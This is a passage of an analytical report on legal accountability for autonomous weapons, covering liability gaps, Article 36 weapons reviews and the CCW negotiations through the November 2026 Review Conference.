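Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch (2014) told the first CCW meeting that this doctrine might not work for autonomous weapons, because a commander could not prevent an unforeseeable attack or punish a robot afterwards. More basically, command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot commit one. The doctrine still applies when human subordinates misuse the weapon.

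Heyns doubted whether commanders would understand the complex programming well enough to justify criminal liability. Sassòli replied that an operator need only know what the system can and cannot do. This seems right, if incomplete. Pilots need to know how far from the target a bomb may land, but not how its guidance software works. An operator who uses a weapon outside its known limits could be at fault even without understanding its programming.

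### The testing problem

Sassòli's answer works only if someone has established what the weapon can and cannot do. According to a 2010 US Air Force report that Weizmann cites, testers could examine only a small share of the situations a highly autonomous system might face.

If a weapon's behaviour depends on 20 conditions, each either present or absent, such as rain, smoke or a nearby vehicle, there are 2²⁰, or about one million, combinations to test. A simulator that tested one per second would finish in 12 days. With 40 conditions, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the same simulator would need almost 35,000 years.

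Engineers can estimate how often the weapon fails by testing a sample of the possible combinations. The estimate is reliable only if the sample resembles the conditions in which people will use the weapon, including any deception by the enemy.

Even a reliable failure rate might not help a prosecutor. Suppose tests show that one strike in 1,000 will hit civilians by mistake. For a single strike, the commander has good reason to expect no mistake. Over 5,000 independent strikes, the chance of at least one mistake is:

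1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The commander of the whole campaign can thus be almost certain that the weapon will hit civilians at some point, but unable to foresee which strike will. A criminal court usually considers particular attacks, and the defence could argue that the failure was very unlikely in each one.

### How serious is the accountability gap?

Heyns called the possible result an accountability gap or "vacuum". He argued that if no one is suitable to hold responsible, states should consider the weapon unethical and unlawful. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, similarly concluded that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability, according to the law school's summary.

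People already cause deaths in war for which nobody is criminally responsible, which is a problem for Heyns's conclusion. If a well-tested guided bomb malfunctions and hits a house, the pilot has normally committed no crime. International humanitarian law does not forbid such bombs on that ground, and the works Heyns cites for his conclusion are about ethics. Sassòli's view therefore fits existing law better when a weapon is well understood and rarely fails.

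But the comparison with a guided bomb weakens as the weapon becomes less predictable. If commanders could avoid blame by choosing a machine that nobody understands, they would have an incentive to choose one. This seems the best version of the argument that there is an accountability gap, and it supports restricting unpredictable weapons, not every autonomous weapon.

A similar problem can arise when a person formally approves each target. Human Rights Watch argues that some AI tools for choosing targets cannot show how they reached their results, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Its later statement, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes military adoption of AI as "a global phenomenon" and notes that the group has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools. Weizmann's definition excludes tools that only advise a person, even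 though the person may understand the recommendation no better than an operator understands an autonomous weapon.

### Prosecuting companies

The ICC can try only human beings, so only a national court could try a manufacturer. Some countries do not recognise corporate criminal responsibility. The tests differ among those that do, but a prosecutor commonly has to show that a senior person had the necessary knowledge or intent, or that the company's organisation allowed the crime to happen.

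Knowledge is easiest to prove when a company sells a product to a customer it knows is committing crimes. In 1946, a British military court convicted the owner and a senior manager of the firm Tesch & Stabenow, who had supplied Zyklon B gas knowing that the SS was using it to murder people. Knowledge would be much harder to prove if an autonomous weapon failed unexpectedly. Heyns pointed out that a vast number of people would help to make such a weapon, and that probably no single person would understand how all its components interact.

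### Holding the state responsible

A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is usually easy because soldiers and police officers act for the state, even when they disobey orders. A claimant generally does not have to prove any individual's intent. In *McCann*, for example, the court held the United Kingdom responsible although it did not blame the soldiers who fired.

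State responsibility therefore leaves a smaller gap than criminal law does. Heyns suggested placing more emphasis on states, except where armed groups use the weapons.

Foreseeability can still matter, because a claimant has to prove a breach. An unforeseeable accident, like the strike on the convoy in the radar example, might not breach the rule on proportionality in attack. Enforcement is also difficult. An international court needs jurisdiction, which usually depends on the state's consent, and state immunity generally prevents national courts from hearing claims against a foreign state over what its armed forces did in war. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in 2012, in a case about German war crimes in Italy.

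### Suing for damages

Victims might instead sue the manufacturer or programmer. In a negligence claim, they would have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict product liability, they would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. However, a weapon that kills the wrong person is not necessarily defective, particularly if the manufacturer warned the army about the risk.

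In the United States, Human Rights Watch noted, contractors also generally have immunity for harm caused by their products. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a military helicopter, a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

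Victims would also face practical obstacles. Heyns observed that they would often have to sue in a foreign country without the money to do so. A successful claim would compensate them but not punish anyone.

### Proposed remedies

Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, dividing it among several people, and changing the rules on command responsibility. Naming someone in advance would make it easier to know whom to investigate, but it would be unfair to convict that person of a serious crime for something they could neither foresee nor prevent.

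Weizmann's remedies include prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon whose behaviour is neither foreseeable nor under effective human control. As worded, this would permit an unpredictable weapon if a person can effectively control it, and an uncontrolled weapon if its behaviour is foreseeable. Since her definition covers only weapons without a human override, the prohibition would depend mostly on foreseeability, unless "control" includes limits that people set before launch. States would still have to decide how predictable a weapon must be.

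The proposal would focus the legal question on the decision to launch. If states made a breach a crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander used a weapon knowing that nobody could adequately predict or control it, but not that the commander foresaw the particular deaths that followed.

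## Are national weapons reviews enough, and what has the CCW decided?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This check comes much earlier than prosecution, which is possible only after a weapon has done harm. If these reviews worked well, an autonomous weapon that nobody could use lawfully would never reach soldiers, and the case for a new treaty would be weaker. Governments in the CCW have disagreed about how far they can rely on such reviews.

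### Who must review weapons

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not joined, though the United States has reviewed its new weapons since 1974 under its own policy.

Weizmann notes a dispute over whether customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined, also requires reviews. The ICRC reasons that a state cannot reliably obey the bans on unlawful weapons unless it checks the weapons it buys, so the duty to review follows from obligations every state already has. Sceptics reply that custom depends on what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and few states have publicly confirmed that they have a regular review procedure. The evidence of state practice seems to favour the sceptics. But a state that skips the review still breaks the law if it uses an unlawful weapon.

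### What a reviewer looks for

Some treaties ban particular types of weapon, and a reviewer has to check whether a new weapon is one of them. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines covers munitions set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. For states that have joined, a buried charge with a sophisticated sensor could still count as a banned mine. A gun turret that fires at the same person probably would not, though it could cause much the same harm.

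The reviewer must also apply general rules. A weapon is unlawful if it by nature causes unnecessary suffering to combatants, or if it is intended or likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Autonomy has little bearing on either test, since a bullet causes the same wound whether a person or a machine aimed it. Autonomy matters much more to the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. A weapon falls under this ban if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

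Weizmann includes human rights law among the rules to check, which matters if police, or soldiers doing police work, will use the weapon. The UN Human Rights Committee similarly wrote in 2018, in *General comment No. 36*, that states must consider how new weapons affect the right to life. But Article 36 mentions only "warfare", so a prison service buying an automatic gun for its fence could argue that the article does not cover the purchase.

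### When reviews happen

Article 36 covers every stage from study to adoption, so a single review at the end is not enough. Engineers can still change the design after an early review, and a later review has better evidence because the finished weapon can be tested. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review, since it may have joined treaties that the seller has not.

Software updates make it harder to say when a weapon is new. Suppose the radar-hunting weapon in the earlier example passes its review, and a year later an update adds a second model of radar to its list of targets. If some civilian airports use that model, the update has changed the weapon's legal position without changing any hardware. A careful state would review the weapon again. But an army that updates its software every week cannot repeat a full review each time, and Article 36 doesn't specify how big a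 change must be to require a new one.

### Approval with conditions

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" lets a reviewer do more than approve or reject a weapon outright. Weizmann points out that a review can restrict a weapon to certain settings. A reviewer could approve the radar-hunting weapon for open-sea searches of up to six hours and forbid its use near towns. This fits her view that autonomous weapons are easiest to use lawfully in static, uncluttered places.

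The conditions help only if they reach the people who launch the weapon, through training, manuals or limits in the software. A review may also miss later uses. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, reviewers should consider the weapon's normal use, as the state expects it at the time. If the navy orders the weapon for use at sea, the reviewer may never examine what it would do beside a road, where an army short of weapons may want to use it a few years later.

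### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, covers cases that no treaty regulates. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, people in such cases remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could fail this test even if no specific rule banned them. Schmitt thought the clause now mattered little, because it applies only where treaties leave a gap and treaties now cover a great deal. The International Court of Justice gave some support to the broader view in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, calling the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the court did not hold that the clause by itself made nuclear weapons illegal.

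A defence ministry's lawyer seems unlikely to reject a weapon on this ground alone, because nobody has settled how to measure public conscience, and opinion polls, religious leaders and government statements can conflict. The clause works better as a reason for states to make new law, which is mainly how campaigners for a treaty use it. Their demand for a treaty suggests that they do not expect the clause to be enough.

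### Why reviews may fail

Weizmann admits that reviews have weaknesses. Highly autonomous weapons are so hard to test that a reviewer may have to approve or reject one on little evidence. Vested interests are another problem, because the ministry that reviews a weapon has often paid for its development, and the manufacturer supplies much of the data.

States also have no duty to publish the results. They have reason to keep them secret, because an enemy could use a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails. But outsiders then cannot tell whether a state reviewed a weapon properly, or at all. In his 2013 UN report, excerpted in the ICRC's online casebook, Heyns described the process as "one of internal introspection, not external inspection". He recommended that states be as open as possible about how they carry out reviews, which would let others judge the method without seeing the results.

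Even if reviews were open, two states could honestly review the same radar-hunting weapon and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what counts as a "specific military objective". Reviewers can also only apply existing law. If the law does not require a person to control each attack, they have no legal ground to reject a weapon merely because nobody does. This seems a stronger objection to relying on reviews than secrecy or vested interests, because it would apply even to a perfect review.

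### The argument in Geneva, 2014 and 2015

Weizmann's briefing has a table of the positions of 15 of the 87 states that attended the CCW's first meeting of experts in May 2014. Wareham (2015) writes in *Report on Activities* that the main point of agreement for many participants was the need for meaningful human control over targeting and attacks. Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a ban, so her account comes from one side of the debate.

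Ninety countries attended the second meeting, in April 2015. Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States recommended Article 36 reviews as a way to assess autonomous weapons, although the United States had not ratified the treaty that contains Article 36.

The five did not all oppose a further standard. Of them, only the Czech Republic and the Netherlands also appear on Wareham's list of states interested in meaningful human control. France found that concept "too vague". Israel said that careful use of autonomous weapons might even improve compliance with the law of war. Israel and the United States were the only states that explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons.

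Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their calls for a pre-emptive ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them. The campaign considered a requirement for meaningful human control equivalent to a ban, since it would outlaw any weapon that lacked such control. Participants also paid considerable attention to the Martens Clause, which Russia and others raised.

In its closing statement, the ICRC said that encouraging national reviews was no substitute for considering international legal and ethical limits on autonomy, and the campaign agreed. Neither argued that states should stop reviewing weapons, and a state could support both reviews and a treaty without contradiction.

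### Did the briefing influence the talks?

There is no good evidence that Weizmann's briefing changed any state's position. Its clearest later use is a citation in the ICRC's position paper, 11 years after the briefing was published. That citation concerns which weapons exist, not her conclusions about the law. No CCW working paper or government statement is known to cite the briefing, though delegates may have read it without citing it.

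The Academy held a side event on autonomous weapons in 2017, when the CCW's formal expert group began its work. According to the Academy, the event drew on Brehm's later briefing, *Defending the Boundary*, and a Harvard study, *War-Algorithm Accountability*. The event is evidence that the Academy took part in the debate, but not that Weizmann's briefing influenced it.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

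Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the CCW's parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, after a third informal meeting in 2016. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which repeats the language of Article 36. Under that principle, states must make the determination "in accordance with" their obligations under international law, which leaves open whether states outside the Protocol are obliged to make it.

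In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it needed almost all the time available.

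Weapons reviews remained on the agenda in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists an Australian paper on expert meetings about the legal review of autonomous weapons, and a paper from Pakistan on the elements of an international legal instrument.

The group worked from a draft called the rolling text. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is closer to the Pentagon's definition than to Weizmann's. Agreement on this wording was provisional, because the group treated no part of the text as final until all of it was agreed.

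In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). The convention has 128 parties, so 66 would be enough to win a majority vote, but the CCW decides by consensus.

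The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of its chair's remarks to the conference's preparatory committee. Reaching consensus required concessions, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report as heavily watered down. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his article gives the most detailed account of what followed in November.

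### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. The ICRC explained in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that it wanted the conference to start work on a new protocol. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

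Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign's count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The text nevertheless became weaker as the deadline approached, and Løvold describes how its wording changed:

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
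| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Alternatives in brackets: "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", with prohibitions and restrictions |
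| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. It also reportedly objected to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Both that mention and the word "negotiate" were removed.

The American role is less clear. Løvold blames both countries and says the United States helped weaken the text, but the specific objections he reports from the last night are Russian. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), says that advocacy groups blamed mainly Russia, and that both countries want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also named Russia among the states slowing the talks on Friday. The United States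 has long preferred non-binding measures and proposed a code of conduct in 2021.

### What the new mandate means

States now have until 2028 to work out an instrument, and the rules they suggest could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the UN had put off the rules.

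The change of verb may matter less than the reaction to it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that treaty in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's specifies only an "instrument". Losing the word "protocol" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was therefore more serious than the change of verb.

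The new mandate is a small step forward from the 2023 one because states are now supposed to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. Any state can still block its adoption, which is more power than a state needs to protect itself, since CCW protocols bind only the parties that consent to them. Russia could stay out of a new protocol, but the consensus rule also lets it prevent other states from making one within the CCW.

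A protocol's content is just as uncertain. During the week, delegates discussed wording under which it would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Such a protocol could still help national reviewers, because states would have to settle some of the questions on which their lawyers now disagree. Unlike a rule requiring human control, though, it would not give reviewers a new ground for rejecting a weapon.

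Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could use the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. But a vote for more talks commits a state to much less than joining a treaty does. Willing states could also negotiate a treaty in a separate process, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States joined neither of those treaties. Five European states that border Russia have recently left the mine treaty, so a treaty without the major military powers may be hard to sustain when its members feel threatened by one of them.
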